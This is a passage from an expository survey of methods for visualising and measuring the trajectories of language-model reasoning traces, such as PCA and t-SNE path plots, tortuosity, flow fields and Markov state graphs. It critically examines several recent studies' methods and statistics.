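A density map shows where states gather at each stage, but it does not show how individual traces move from one stage to the next. A trajectory plot does this by drawing each state as a point and joining the points of each trace in order. It is the simplest way to show temporal order, because the lines can be added to any projection. But the lines are only as reliable as the positions they join, so the more careful studies also measure the path in feature space.

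### One set of axes for all traces

To make a trajectory plot, a researcher pools the states from all traces, fits one projection to them, and connects each trace's projected states in order. Arrowheads, a colour gradient from early to late, or an animation show the direction of each path.

The pooled fit matters even for PCA. Suppose one trace moves 10 units in feature space and another moves 10 units at right angles to it. PCA aligns its first axis with the direction of greatest variation, so separate fits would draw both paths as the same horizontal line. A single fit to both shows the right angle. PCA also centres each dataset on its own mean, so separate fits would hide any distance between the traces.

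In *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) compared models that reason about images in latent vectors before writing an answer. They fitted a single PCA to the hidden states of the original model, its hidden states after training for latent reasoning, and the vocabulary embeddings (one vector per word piece), then drew the path of each answer on the first two components. Two earlier training methods, LVR and Monet, produced latent states well away from those of the original model, and their paths for different images almost coincided. Successful paths tended to stay connected to the original model's region, while failed ones more often remained outside it.

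Cui and colleagues think the gap partly explains why their own method outperforms LVR and Monet. But in their results, LVR and Monet beat the original model in nine of ten comparisons (two methods on five benchmarks), so distance from the original states can't be very harmful in itself. The near-identical paths are more worrying. A direct comparison of latent states from different images, which does not depend on the plot, also found them much more alike under LVR and Monet.

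In a pooled fit, however, the largest group has the most influence on the axes. Two groups whose centres are a distance D apart add w(1 − w)D² to the variance along the line between them, where w is one group's share of the points. That is 0.25D² for groups of equal size but only 0.01D² if one group has 1% of the points. A vocabulary can outnumber the states of a few hundred short traces, so PCA may leave out the directions in which those traces differ. Sampling the same number of points from each group would avoid this.

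Each t-SNE run produces its own coordinates, so vectors must be pooled in a single run to be compared. In *LASAR*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that navigates simulated buildings and summarises its surroundings in a vector at each moment. To show one journey, they ran t-SNE once on its vectors together with 2,000 reference vectors. The reference points form a faint background showing the types of room, and a line with a colour gradient traces the journey across it.

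Tang and colleagues conclude that the agent's state moves smoothly from one room cluster to the next. The plot is decent evidence that the state resembles other states from the same kind of room, since t-SNE keeps close neighbours together. It is weak evidence of smoothness, because t-SNE can create or destroy smoothness and the plot shows only one journey. The same figure compares two models, using a separate t-SNE run for each. Readers can see that one model's states form tighter room clusters, but they cannot compare positions between those panels.

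### What a background can add

A linear projection allows a more informative background. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (2026) plots the states of a model that solves mazes by updating a latent vector 512 times. PCA fitted to the 513 states of one run kept 77.0% of their variance, which is unremarkable because a long random walk would give about 76%. To colour the background, the researchers reconstructed a full state for each point on a 400 × 260 grid, setting the omitted components to their mean, and ran the model's prediction layer on it. The colours therefore show roughly what the model would predict in each part of the plot.

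The paper warns that the omitted components can change the prediction without moving the point, so it also gives the predictions at the 513 actual states. These confirm that the run repeatedly visited both prediction regions. Ordinary t-SNE can't provide this kind of background because it has no formula for turning a place on the plot back into a state.

Adding a third principal component can change how the tokens appear to be arranged. *A\*-Thought-V2* (2026) plots the text and latent tokens of a 9-billion-parameter model on one AIME problem. The latent tokens form a compact cluster apart from the text in two dimensions, but occupy an intermediate region along the path in three. PCA can shrink distances between points but not enlarge them, so the gap in the two-dimensional plot is more reliable than the compactness of the cluster.

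Some features appear in any projection. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) follows a sentence as a model repeatedly resamples its words. It joins the sentence embeddings with lines, coloured from warm to cool, and finds tight clusters, or traps, where the same sentence keeps recurring. Identical sentences have identical vectors, so PCA draws them at the same point. However, sentences drawn at the same point are not necessarily identical, and the paper notes that the 766 dimensions outside the plot may contain more traps.

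### Measuring the path

The usual measures use the states z₁, z₂, … in feature space. The table shows their values for a path from (0,0) to (1,0) to (1,1) and back to (1,0).

| Measure | Definition | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step length | Distance from each state to the next | 1, 1, 1 |
| Direction consistency | Cosine of the angle between successive steps | 0, −1 |
| Arc length | Sum of the step lengths | 3 |
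| Net displacement | Distance from the first state to the last | 1 |
| Tortuosity | Arc length divided by net displacement | 3 |
| Log ratio of steps | Logarithm of each step's length divided by the previous step's | 0, 0 |
| Menger curvature | One over the radius of the circle through three successive states | 1.41, undefined |

The path turns through a right angle, giving a cosine of 0, and then reverses completely, giving −1. Direction consistency compares two steps, unlike the cosine similarity between two states, which many studies use to measure how far the model moved.

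Curvature becomes unreliable when a path doubles back. The last three states of the example include the same point twice, so they don't determine a unique circle. If the path instead ended very close to (1,0), the curvature could be anything between 0 and 2, depending on the direction from which it approached. The cosine and the distance to earlier states are therefore better for detecting returns to an earlier idea.

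The inverse of tortuosity, net displacement divided by arc length, has several names. Tristram and colleagues call it straightness, and *Landscape of Thoughts* calls it speed. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) calls it TAS and computes it token by token from the hidden states of a model's middle layer.

These measures should be computed in feature space, but *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) computes arc length and tortuosity after PCA, on vectors that represent how each reasoning step draws on an image. In the example above, the true tortuosity is 3. Keeping only the horizontal coordinate gives 0, 1, 1, 1, which has a tortuosity of 1, the value for a straight path. Keeping only the vertical coordinate gives 0, 0, 1, 0, which ends where it started, so its tortuosity is infinite.

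Even in feature space, the number of steps affects measures such as straightness, as the earlier random-walk example showed. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) found in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* that the number of generated tokens strongly affects such measures in real traces. Models write more on harder problems, so comparing easy and hard problems without adjusting for length is misleading.

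They removed the part of each measure that length could predict, and what remained was still related to difficulty in programming, mathematics and logic problems. The clearest effect of reasoning training was in programming, where harder problems produced more direct paths in reasoning models than in comparable models without that training. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) uses measures from the first 20% of tokens to predict whether an answer will be correct.

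### An animation of DeepSeek-R1

One of the best-known trajectory plots is an animation of DeepSeek-R1 answering questions such as how a bicycle works. According to the podcast episode *Unlocking the Mind of R1*, the animation's creator saved R1's reasoning traces as text, turned them into vectors with an OpenAI embedding model and plotted the vectors in sequence with t-SNE. The animation therefore shows embeddings of R1's text rather than its hidden states.

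The creator measured the jumps between consecutive thoughts using the cosine similarity of the original embeddings, so t-SNE did not distort them. Averaged over ten answers, the jumps seemed to show a "search" phase with large steps, a stable "thinking" phase and a "concluding" phase.

The creator offered these phases as a visual impression, and they need a more formal test. The charts rescale the similarities to run from 0 to 1, so they would fill their full height even if all the original values lay between 0.80 and 0.84. Ten answers is also a very small sample. Plotting the original values for each answer, alongside answers with their thoughts in random order, would show whether the phases are larger than chance variation.

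### The same logic in different words

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, tested whether the shape of a path reflects an argument's logic or only its subject. (A different team wrote *Landscape of Thoughts*.) They had GPT-5 write 30 logical arguments of 8 to 16 steps and reword each for 20 topics, such as weather and sports, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The full set has 2,430 sequences.

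They ran the text through open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and averaged the final-layer hidden states over the tokens of each step. Each state depends on the preceding text. They then compared pairs of sequences that shared a logical structure, a topic or a language, using the positions of the states, the change from each state to the next (which they call velocity) and the curvature. The table shows the results for the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, with cosine similarities for position and velocity and correlations for curvature.

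| What the sequences share | Position | Velocity | Curvature | Curvature after shuffling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Language mainly affects where the hidden states lie, and logic how their trajectory curves. The other five models showed the same pattern. An ordinary scatter plot of these states would therefore mostly separate the languages and hide what the arguments have in common. This is good evidence that changes between states can contain information that their positions obscure.

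Zhou, Wang and colleagues take the result as evidence that logic controls the speed and direction of the path. The effect on direction is modest, since a cosine of 0.17 corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees. The larger effect on curvature could have a simpler cause. Versions of the same argument probably share a pattern of long and short sentences, or of premises and conclusions, and either pattern could affect the distances between states.

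Shuffling the sentences before running the model reduced the velocity and curvature similarities almost to zero, but this does not rule out the simpler explanation. If each version had its own random order, step 5 of one would no longer correspond to step 5 of another, and any shared pattern of sentence lengths would also disappear. A better control would apply the same shuffle to every version of an argument, so that the steps still correspond but the logic is out of order.

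The experiment also concerns how models read arguments, because GPT-5 wrote all the arguments and the other models only processed them. Zhou, Wang and colleagues say that they study understanding and cannot relate their measures to the accuracy of a model's answers.

### Whether the steps lie on a smooth curve

A line between two states suggests that the model passed through the points in between. *The Geometry of Reasoning* makes this assumption explicit by hypothesising that the states are samples from a smooth curve. On its own, this hypothesis can hardly fail, because a smooth curve can be drawn through any finite sequence of different points. The paper accepts that the hypothesis cannot be tested rigorously because text comes in discrete pieces, and says it does not claim the model computes in continuous time.

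As a partial check, the paper plots the step lengths for six answers to one mathematics problem and finds no abrupt jumps. But step length does not measure direction. The path in the worked example would pass this check because its three steps all have length 1, even though it turns sharply and then reverses.

The way a researcher computes the states can also make a path look smooth. *The Geometry of Reasoning* finds that embeddings of separate steps wander randomly, while states that include all the previous text form a more orderly flow. If an embedding model averages over the whole text so far, and the steps have similar lengths, the tenth step moves the average only about a tenth of the way towards its own content, so the path seems to settle down whatever the later steps contain. The similarity experiment avoids this problem because it averages only over the tokens of the current step.

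Token-by-token paths are far from smooth. *The Geometry of Thought* analyses more than 25,000 traces from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, covering legal, scientific, programming and mathematical problems. The average cosine between successive steps was about −0.4 in every subject and both models. The paper describes this zigzag as a universal feature of transformers and suggests that the model's attention and feedforward layers push in opposite directions.

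That explanation does not fit the measurement well. Attention and feedforward layers alternate while the model processes a single token, but the zigzag appears between the final-layer states of successive tokens. A more ordinary explanation is that a large part of each hidden state is specific to its token. Unrelated vectors would give about −0.5, as in the earlier discussion of latent reasoning.

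The cosine can be −0.4 even when the underlying path is perfectly straight. Suppose each state is the sum of a point moving along a line at constant speed and an unrelated part for the current token. If the squared length of the unrelated part is seven times that of a forward step, the cosine averages (1 − 7)/(1 + 14) = −0.4. Averaging over the tokens in a reasoning step would remove much of the unrelated part and might reveal the line. The zigzag is therefore evidence against smooth curves at the token level, but reasoning steps might still follow one.

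### Six latent steps drawn five ways

In 2026, Duraipandian and colleagues drew the same latent traces with PCA, t-SNE, UMAP, PHATE and dynamic mode decomposition, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the projections. They used versions of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) trained with two methods, COCONUT and CODI. COCONUT feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input, and its training gradually replaces written steps with these vectors. CODI trains the model so that its hidden state where the answer begins matches the one it has when it reasons in words. Each model produced six vectors for each of 8,792 grade-school problems, or 52,752 states per model.

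Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) is the only one of the five methods that uses the order of the states. It looks for a matrix A that turns each state into the next as accurately as possible:

zₜ₊₁ ≈ A zₜ

The eigenvectors of A, called modes, are directions in which each step multiplies the state by a fixed number, the eigenvalue. After five steps, the part of the state along a mode shrinks to 3% of its original size if the eigenvalue is 0.5, and grows to 1.6 times its original size if the eigenvalue is 1.1. Duraipandian and colleagues plotted the states along the two leading modes. Shuffling the order of the states would change A, and therefore the plot.

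| Method | COCONUT | CODI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PCA | Early steps at the bottom, late steps at the top, middle steps between them | Early steps on the left, late steps on the right |
| t-SNE | Disc with an island for the last step and the first step scattered around the edge | Disc with small groups that run into one another |
| UMAP | A separate region for each step | Middle steps in one cluster, first and last steps in another |
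| PHATE | A separate region for each step, with the first and last close together | Two lobes with the steps mixed |
| DMD | Butterfly shape, with steps spreading out from the centre | Two tight lobes at every step |

t-SNE showed the average paths of correct and incorrect COCONUT traces as overlapping zigzags and barely separated the two groups. PCA did no better on correctness, and its two average paths were nearly identical. It did show the order much more clearly, with an axis that ran from early to late steps. Because PCA was fitted to thousands of traces together, one wandering trace could not have produced this axis. Still, it may only reflect the model keeping track of which of the six vectors it is on.

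t-SNE used a neighbour perplexity of 5, so each state had about five effective neighbours among more than 50,000. This leaves little information about larger structure and may partly explain the shapeless discs. It cannot be the whole explanation, because UMAP and PHATE also used five neighbours and gave each COCONUT step its own region.

The plots also differ in ways that affect the conclusions. For CODI, PCA shows movement from early to late steps, UMAP separates the middle steps from the first and last, and PHATE mixes the steps together. For COCONUT, Duraipandian and colleagues read the t-SNE island as the last step collapsing into a small region, but read the DMD plot as the late steps spreading out. These readings cannot both describe the overall spread of the same states. Measuring the states' average distance from their mean at each step, in feature space, would show whether they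 contract or spread out.

A more basic problem with the DMD plots is that the traces may not share axes. The appendix gives the decomposition a rank of five, the number of transitions in a single trace, which suggests that the study fitted a separate matrix to each trace. The sign of a mode is also arbitrary, so similar traces could land on opposite sides of the plot and create two lobes or a pair of butterfly wings. Fitting each trace separately would also not test the linear model, because with 768 dimensions some matrix will almost always reproduce five transitions exactly. This casts doubt on the study's claim that CODI's reasoning moves between two modes.

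The measurements in feature space also need care. Duraipandian and colleagues use the log ratio of successive step lengths as a substitute for Lyapunov sensitivity, the rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. COCONUT took a short step from its second to its third vector, which they interpret as possible premature convergence. The log ratio then rose sharply at the third vector, which they interpret as the model branching out. But that ratio divides the length of the next step by the length of the short one, so a return to the normal step length is enough to produce the rise. For example, step lengths of 10, 5 and 10 would give log ratios of −0.69 and 0.69.

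A more direct test added noise to the input embeddings and reran the models. With small and medium amounts of noise, traces that ended in wrong answers moved further from their original paths, at least in the models trained with SIM-CoT, a method that ties each latent vector to a written step.

According to the study's discussion, paths with shorter arc lengths lead to correct answers in CODI, but the measurements in its appendix show slightly longer paths for correct answers in both CODI and COCONUT. The study also combines the training and test questions of GSM8K, the collection on which the models were trained, and about 85% of the questions come from the training set. Differences between correct and incorrect traces may therefore partly reflect memorisation.

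### Crowded plots and average paths

Individual paths are readable only when a plot shows a few of them. Joining the states of all 8,792 latent traces would take 43,960 lines, even though each has only six states. The plots in *LASAR* and *A\*-Thought-V2* each show a single example, and the one in *The Geometry of Reasoning* shows six answers to one problem. Such plots show what a path can look like, but not how common such paths are, especially if the researcher chose the example after looking at many.

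The usual solution for large sets is to draw a path through the centroids, the average positions at each step. These averages are meaningful with PCA but can mislead with t-SNE. If half the traces cluster on the left and half on the right, their centroid is in the empty space between the clusters. If the points at each step are scattered across a disc, every centroid is near the middle, and the path through them is short. The overlapping t-SNE paths for correct and incorrect answers are therefore weak evidence that the two groups reason alike.

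Even an accurate average may describe few of the individual traces. *The Geometry of Thought* measures how closely traces follow the average with an alignment score, the average cosine between each trace's net displacement and the mean displacement of all traces. The score was about 0.95 for mathematics but 0.46 to 0.63 for programming, so an average arrow would represent the mathematics traces far better. Some of the agreement between traces may come from their format, because every trace starts at the end of a prompt and many finish with the same kind of answer line.

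Most of these plots also come from small models. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) animates trajectories across layers for five families of prompts and concludes that their geometry does not depend on model capacity, but the largest of its three models has only 1.5 billion parameters. The conclusion may not hold for larger models, since *The Geometry of Thought* found that alignment on its legal tasks rose from 0.72 in the 8-billion-parameter model to 0.94 in the 70-billion-parameter one.

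## Flow fields and state graphs built from many traces

Lines show the direction of a few traces well, but thousands of them overlap too much to read, and a density landscape shows no direction. Flow fields and state graphs summarise many traces while keeping some of the direction. A flow field divides a plot into cells and draws an arrow in each for the average direction of the traces passing through. A state graph groups similar steps into nodes and counts how often traces move from one node to another, so it doesn't need positions on a plot.

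### Building a flow field

The clearest worked case uses human storytelling instead of model reasoning. Nour, McNamee and colleagues (2025), in *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models*, asked 1,100 people to type out the story of Cinderella and a description of a typical day. They divided each account into short utterances (a median of 16 for Cinderella), turned every utterance into a vector with an OpenAI embedding model, and built the flow field as follows:

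1. Smooth each account slightly by blending each vector with its neighbours in time.
2. Fit one PCA to the utterances from all accounts and keep the first two components.
3. Lay a 20 × 20 grid over the plot and draw a circle around each of the 400 grid points, with a radius equal to the grid spacing.
4. For each circle, collect every edge that passes through it. An edge is the straight line from one utterance to the next.
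5. Set the length of every edge to 1, keep its direction, and average the edges.
6. Draw the average as an arrow, longer where more edges pass and more intensely coloured where they agree better.

PCA is linear, so the directions can be averaged, but setting every length to 1 means the arrows don't show where the stories moved quickly. An edge also counts in every circle it crosses, even where no story has an utterance. Nour and colleagues found that the stories mostly make small moves with occasional large jumps, and each jump can add arrows to empty parts of the plot.

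### Opposite flows and two-way traffic

Suppose 100 traces each have three states, one on the left of a plot, one in the middle and one on the right.

| Direction of the traces | States at each place | Average arrow in the middle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All from left to right | 100 | Length 1, pointing right |
| All from right to left | 100 | Length 1, pointing left |
| 50 each way | 100 | Length 0 |

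A density map of all the states is identical in the three cases. The flow field distinguishes the first two, but in the third the arrows cancel, so the busy middle appears still. It would look the same if every trace moved to the middle and turned back, and time slices would not distinguish that from the third case either.

Partial cancellation is harder to spot. If 60 edges point right and 40 point left, their average has a length of 0.2. Multiplying that by the number of edges gives an arrow as long as one for 20 edges that all point right. The paler colour shows that the edges disagree, but not whether they run in two opposite directions or scatter in all directions. Reasoning models often backtrack, so their traces are likely to contain edges that run in opposite directions.

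A radial histogram works better in such places. It is a small wheel with one spoke for each direction, and a spoke is longer when more edges go that way. Nour and colleagues draw one around the average position of each event in the story.

### Alignment and momentum

Nour and colleagues also score individual stories. To measure alignment, they count across all stories how often an edge that starts in circle i ends in circle j, and turn the counts into a 400 × 400 table of probabilities. A story's alignment is the average probability of its edges, so it is high when the story follows the usual route.

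Momentum measures whether a story keeps moving away from where it was. It is the slope of the squared distance between two utterances against the number of steps between them, from 1 to 4, with both on logarithmic scales. A straight path at constant speed has squared distances of 1, 4, 9 and 16, which gives a slope of 2. A random walk has average squared distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives a slope of 1. A path that hovers around one spot has a slope near 0. The initial smoothing shortens distances most between utterances only a few steps apart, which raises the slope, so a value a little above 1 doesn't prove that a story has a direction.

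The study mainly compares two feature spaces. In the first, which uses ordinary embeddings, "Cinderella wears rags" and "Cinderella wears a ballgown" have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, although they belong to different parts of the story. The ballgown utterance and "A carriage made of food" have a similarity of only about 0.25, although those events are adjacent. In the second, which Nour and colleagues call schema space, a classifier turns each utterance into probabilities for eight events of the story, or eleven events of the day.

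Alignment and momentum were both higher in schema space. This partly reflects the classifier's training on event labels that GPT-4o-mini had assigned after reading the story up to that point. The typing times are more independent evidence. People paused longer before an utterance that was further away in schema space, even after accounting for its distance in the ordinary embeddings.

People who described their communication style as eccentric had lower alignment and momentum in schema space, but ordinary embeddings showed no such relation. The scores are weak evidence about a person in general, however. Between the two writing tasks, people's alignment scores correlated at only 0.09 and their momentum scores at 0.12, so scores on one task explain about 1% of the variation in scores on the other.

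### Applying the method to model traces

The grid and the arrows need only vectors in order, so they would work for reasoning traces. However, traces on different questions would lack a shared plot. Everyone who tells Cinderella goes through roughly the same events, whereas these traces share at most general phases such as planning and checking. The nearest equivalent would be many traces on one question, with a list of events written for that question.

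A flow field also needs enough edges at each grid point. The 960 Cinderella stories that Nour and colleagues kept have about 14,400 edges, or 36 per grid point if each edge counts once. A hundred 14-step traces would have 1,300, or about three per grid point. Averaging three unit arrows with random directions gives an arrow about 0.52 long on average, so a cell with few edges can easily appear to have a consistent direction by chance. Using a coarser grid or leaving cells with too few edges blank would prevent this.

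Alignment has a related weakness, because the table of probabilities includes the story being scored. If only one story ever leaves a certain cell, that move has a probability of 1, and the story gets a high score for a move that no other story made. The effect would be larger with a few dozen traces than with 960 stories. Leaving the trace being scored out of the table would fix this.

### From steps to graphs

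In a state graph, moves from state A to state B and from B to A are separate arrows, so they never cancel. In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. They averaged the hidden states over each line of text, pooled these averages across all questions in a benchmark, and sorted them into 200 clusters with K-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. Each cluster became a node, and each trace became a path of arrows between nodes.

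The reasoning model's traces contained about five cycles on average, more than the base model's. A trace's cycle count is the number of times it returns to the node it revisits most. Minegishi and colleagues draw the paths on a three-dimensional t-SNE plot, but they count the cycles on the graph, so t-SNE's distortions don't affect the result.

A cycle is harder to interpret. The nodes include one for addition, one for multiplication and one for remarks beginning with "Wait", so a solution that adds, multiplies and then adds two other numbers contains a cycle even though the model never revisited earlier work.

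Longer traces also have more chances to revisit a node. If every step landed on one of 200 nodes at random, about a third of 14-step traces would contain a cycle, and over 99% of 50-step traces would. Minegishi and colleagues found cycles in more traces as the problems became harder, but longer answers alone could explain this. Cycles are also not always useful. Every trace from the 14-billion-parameter model on olympiad problems contained a cycle, but that model was less accurate than the 32-billion-parameter one and sometimes switched back and forth between languages.

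Building the graph from many traces of a single question makes the nodes more specific. A node might be "the train has covered 120 km" instead of "multiplication", so a trace that revisits it has returned to the same result. The nodes can be as fine as individual statements or as coarse as whole strategies, such as working forwards from the departure or backwards from the arrival. A coarse graph is easier to read than a fine one, which can become as tangled as a line plot, but someone has to decide what counts as a strategy.

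### What a transition matrix forgets

Take three traces that pass through setup (S), computation (C), verification (V) and answer (A):

- S, C, V, C, A
- S, C, V, C, A
- S, C, A

Computation comes before verification twice and before an answer three times. Dividing each count by its row's total gives the transition matrix.

| From | To C | To V | To A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | 1 | 0 | 0 |
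| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| V | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With these probabilities, the graph is a first-order Markov chain, so the next node depends only on the current one. In the traces, the first visit to C led to verification two times out of three, while a return to C always led to an answer. The matrix gives a 40% chance of verification in both cases.

Traces generated from the matrix would therefore differ from the originals. Of the generated traces, 60% would never verify, 24% would verify once and 16% would verify twice or more, whereas in the original set one trace never verifies and two verify once. A reader also can't recover the original set from the matrix, because a different set, with one trace that verifies twice (S, C, V, C, V, C, A) and two that never verify, produces the same matrix.

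A second-order chain, which records the last two nodes, fixes this example because it distinguishes computation after setup from computation after verification. But with four kinds of step, its table has 16 rows instead of 4, which leaves fewer observations in each row.

### Memory in real traces

Chang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *PRISM*, measured how much this matters. They collected traces from four reasoning models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, science and general questions, and had another language model label each step as setup, computation, verification or final answer. A "final answer" need not end the trace, since models often state an answer and carry on. In the first-order matrix, a verification step leads to an answer 12.4% of the time. The second-order table splits this up:

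| Step before the verification | Chance that an answer comes next |
| --- | --- |
| Setup | 2.8% |
| Computation | 5.6% |
| Verification | 5.3% |
| Final answer | 50.6% |

A model checking an answer it has already given usually behaves quite differently from one checking its reading of the question, and the 12.4% figure describes neither case. The 50.6% is an average across models and benchmarks, with a large standard deviation of 23 points. The second-order chain also fitted better overall, on a score that penalises extra parameters.

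A two-step memory is still very short. About 72% of computation steps are followed by another, so a run of computation lasts 3.5 steps on average. By the third step of a run, a second-order chain has lost whatever came before the run, including whether the model has already checked its work.

Chang and colleagues use the first-order matrices to compare correct and incorrect traces. Incorrect traces go from computation to verification more often than correct ones (17.2% against 13.2%) and return from verification to computation less often (28.3% against 34.2%). They conclude that failing traces get stuck in verification.

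The chance that one verification step is followed by another is 46.6% in incorrect traces and 42.1% in correct ones, which gives average runs of about 1.9 and 1.7 steps. "Stuck" is therefore too strong a word for the average incorrect trace. Some traces may loop for much longer, but the matrix can't show them. Incorrect traces also come disproportionately from hard questions, where any trace might need more checking. Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question would control for difficulty.

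The matrices are more convincing when used to show the effect of changing a prompt. When Chang and colleagues told a 7-billion-parameter model to be concise, the chance that computation was followed by more computation fell from 63.6% to 54.9%, and the chance that it was followed by verification rose from 20.5% to 28.4%. The model was writing shorter stretches of computation with more checks between them. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 38.9%, but on 198 questions that is only six more correct answers.

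### Nodes that depend on the clustering

Chang and colleagues chose their four categories in advance. When an algorithm finds the nodes instead, the choice of vectors and settings can determine what the graph shows. In *How Hard Does It Think?*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted the steps of three small models into seven K-means clusters and found that the clusters ran from early setup, through fact retrieval, to a final synthesis.

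Their vectors make a sequence like this almost inevitable. For each step, they build a matrix by summing contributions from the hidden states of all the steps so far, and use its 64 largest eigenvalues as the vector. Each new step can raise these eigenvalues but never lower them. The clusters therefore partly measure how much text has accumulated, and a trace is unlikely to return to an earlier cluster even if the model returns to an earlier idea.

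The number of nodes is another choice. Yan (2025), in *External Hippocampus*, built graphs from about 10,000 samples, mostly mathematics problems, by taking the steps one at a time. If a step's embedding has a cosine similarity of at least τ to the centre of an existing node, it joins the most similar node and pulls the centre slightly towards itself. Otherwise it starts a new node. Yan reports the following counts:

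| Threshold τ | Number of nodes |
| --- | --- |
| 0.55 | Over 8,000 |
| 0.75 | 3,345 for Qwen 2.5 3B, 3,647 for Phi-3-mini |
| 0.85 | Under 1,000 |

These node counts change in the wrong direction. A lower similarity threshold lets more steps join an existing node, so it should produce fewer nodes. For example, two steps with a similarity of 0.6 share a node at τ = 0.55 but not at 0.75. The two extreme counts may have been swapped, or the thresholds may refer to distances. Either way, a plausible change in the threshold altered the number of nodes more than eightfold, and with it the number of apparent returns and loops.

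Yan's procedure could also produce a different graph if whole traces were shuffled, even with the order within each trace unchanged, because the centres move as steps join them. A procedure that merges any two similar steps can join unrelated steps through a chain of small differences. Requiring each step to resemble every member of its node prevents such chains but creates more nodes.

Automatic clusters can be unstable. In the storytelling study, Nour and colleagues ran a standard topic-finding program on the Cinderella utterances with 45 combinations of settings and got anywhere from 2 to 114 topics. They correlated each story's transitions between topics with the average for the other stories. The mean correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.66 depending on the settings, compared with 0.70 for the eight predefined events. Anyone publishing a state graph should at least show it at several settings.

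### Energy as a measurement and as a metaphor

Wei and colleagues give every step a "reasoning energy". They compare the pattern of similarities among the step's tokens at one layer with the pattern at the next, using a similarity score called CKA that is 1 for identical patterns, and add up the differences:

E = Σ (1 − CKA between layer l and layer l + 1)

The score measures how much the pattern changes across layers. It is not physical energy, and calling it effort is an interpretation, because the model does nearly the same amount of arithmetic for each token whether or not the pattern changes. The length of a step can also affect the score. A two-token step always scores zero, because it has only one pair of tokens and CKA ignores overall scale.

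On grade-school problems, one model's final steps had lower energy in incorrect traces than in correct ones. Wei and colleagues present this only as a correlation. They also trained a classifier to detect incorrect answers from energy statistics, cluster sequence and trace length. They report its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that the classifier flags.

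Even a rule that flags every answer as wrong can have a high F1. If a share p of the answers is wrong, the rule's F1 is 2p/(1 + p).

| Dataset and model | Answers that are wrong | Flag every answer | Wei and colleagues' classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSiQue, Phi-4-mini | 95.0% | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4-mini | 44.9% | 0.620 | 0.621 |
| MATH, Gemma 3 4B | 50.9% | 0.675 | 0.746 |
| StrategyQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 40.9% | 0.581 | 0.491 |

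In 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and model, the classifier is within 0.02 of the trivial rule. The exceptions are the last two rows, where it does better than the rule in one and worse in the other. The classifier sometimes looks better on a measure of how well it ranks the answers. On GSM8K with Phi-4-mini it reached 0.644, where random ranking would get about 0.449. There is probably some signal, but Wei and colleagues never remove only the cluster features, so their results can't show whether the state graph contributes to it.

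Yan's *External Hippocampus* uses a metaphor in which reasoning is energy that flows through a landscape and gets trapped in wells and vortices. The paper actually measures the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. At nodes where fewer than 20% of visits led to a correct answer, the entropy averaged 0.326 bits, compared with 0.582 at normal nodes. The model is therefore more certain of its next token where it tends to fail, which is interesting even without the energy metaphor. When Yan raised the sampling temperature, the entropy rose to 0.612. This increase isn't evidence that the model escaped a well, because a higher temperature flattens the probabilities by definition.

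The "vortices" are groups of nodes in which a path of arrows leads from any node to any other. The largest in the Qwen graph had about 200 nodes. A vortex can form without any single trace looping. If one trace goes from A to B and another goes from B to A, the two nodes form a vortex even though neither trace repeats a node. To find real loops, a researcher has to follow the individual traces.

The largest node with low accuracy had over 1,300 visits, only 11% of which led to a correct answer. When Yan blocked it, accuracy on 500 problems fell from 64.4% to 62.8%, so some successful traces apparently had to pass through it. Steering the model with hints based on the graph raised single-attempt accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, or two to three problems. With up to five guided rounds and a vote, Qwen's accuracy rose to 81.2%, but separating the effect of the graph from that of the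 extra attempts would require running the same rounds without the graph.

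## Prediction and intervention: does the order carry information?

If the order of reasoning steps carries information, a measure that uses that order should predict a model's answers better than one that ignores it. Many studies have found path measures that predict whether an answer is correct, but simpler measures, such as the trace's length or last state, often do about as well. The clearest evidence that order helps comes from studies that predict the next state instead of the answer, or that follow the path across layers.

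### A fair comparison

The fairest test of whether order carries information is to train one classifier on the states of each trace in their original order and another of the same kind on the same states in random order, then compare the two on new questions. Both versions have the same vectors, labels and number of steps, so only the order can explain a difference. If the classifier relies on something other than order, such as a telltale word, it should do about as well when retrained on the shuffled states. *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement* (2026) proposes this test for a study of sentence meaning.

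The test works only for measures that shuffling can change. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026), which tracks instability during reasoning, points out that its main score is the highest value in a sequence, which is the same in any order.

If shuffling the states makes no difference, the result is ambiguous. When each state contains its own step number, the classifier can recover the original order, so shuffling removes no information about it. Subtracting the average state for each step number before shuffling would reduce this problem.

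Length needs a separate control, because models write more on hard questions and a classifier can score well by counting steps. So does position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes, which are simple classifiers that take a hidden state as input. They predict whether copying a state from a chain of thought into another run will succeed. Copying works more often for early states, so a probe could score well by recognising the position alone. The paper therefore trains two control probes:

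- The first learns random labels that are the same for all states at a position, so it can succeed only by recognising the position.
- The second learns real labels shuffled among the states at each position, so it can learn only how often each position succeeds.

The real probe's lead over each control shows how much it detects beyond position.

### Hidden states that contain the step number

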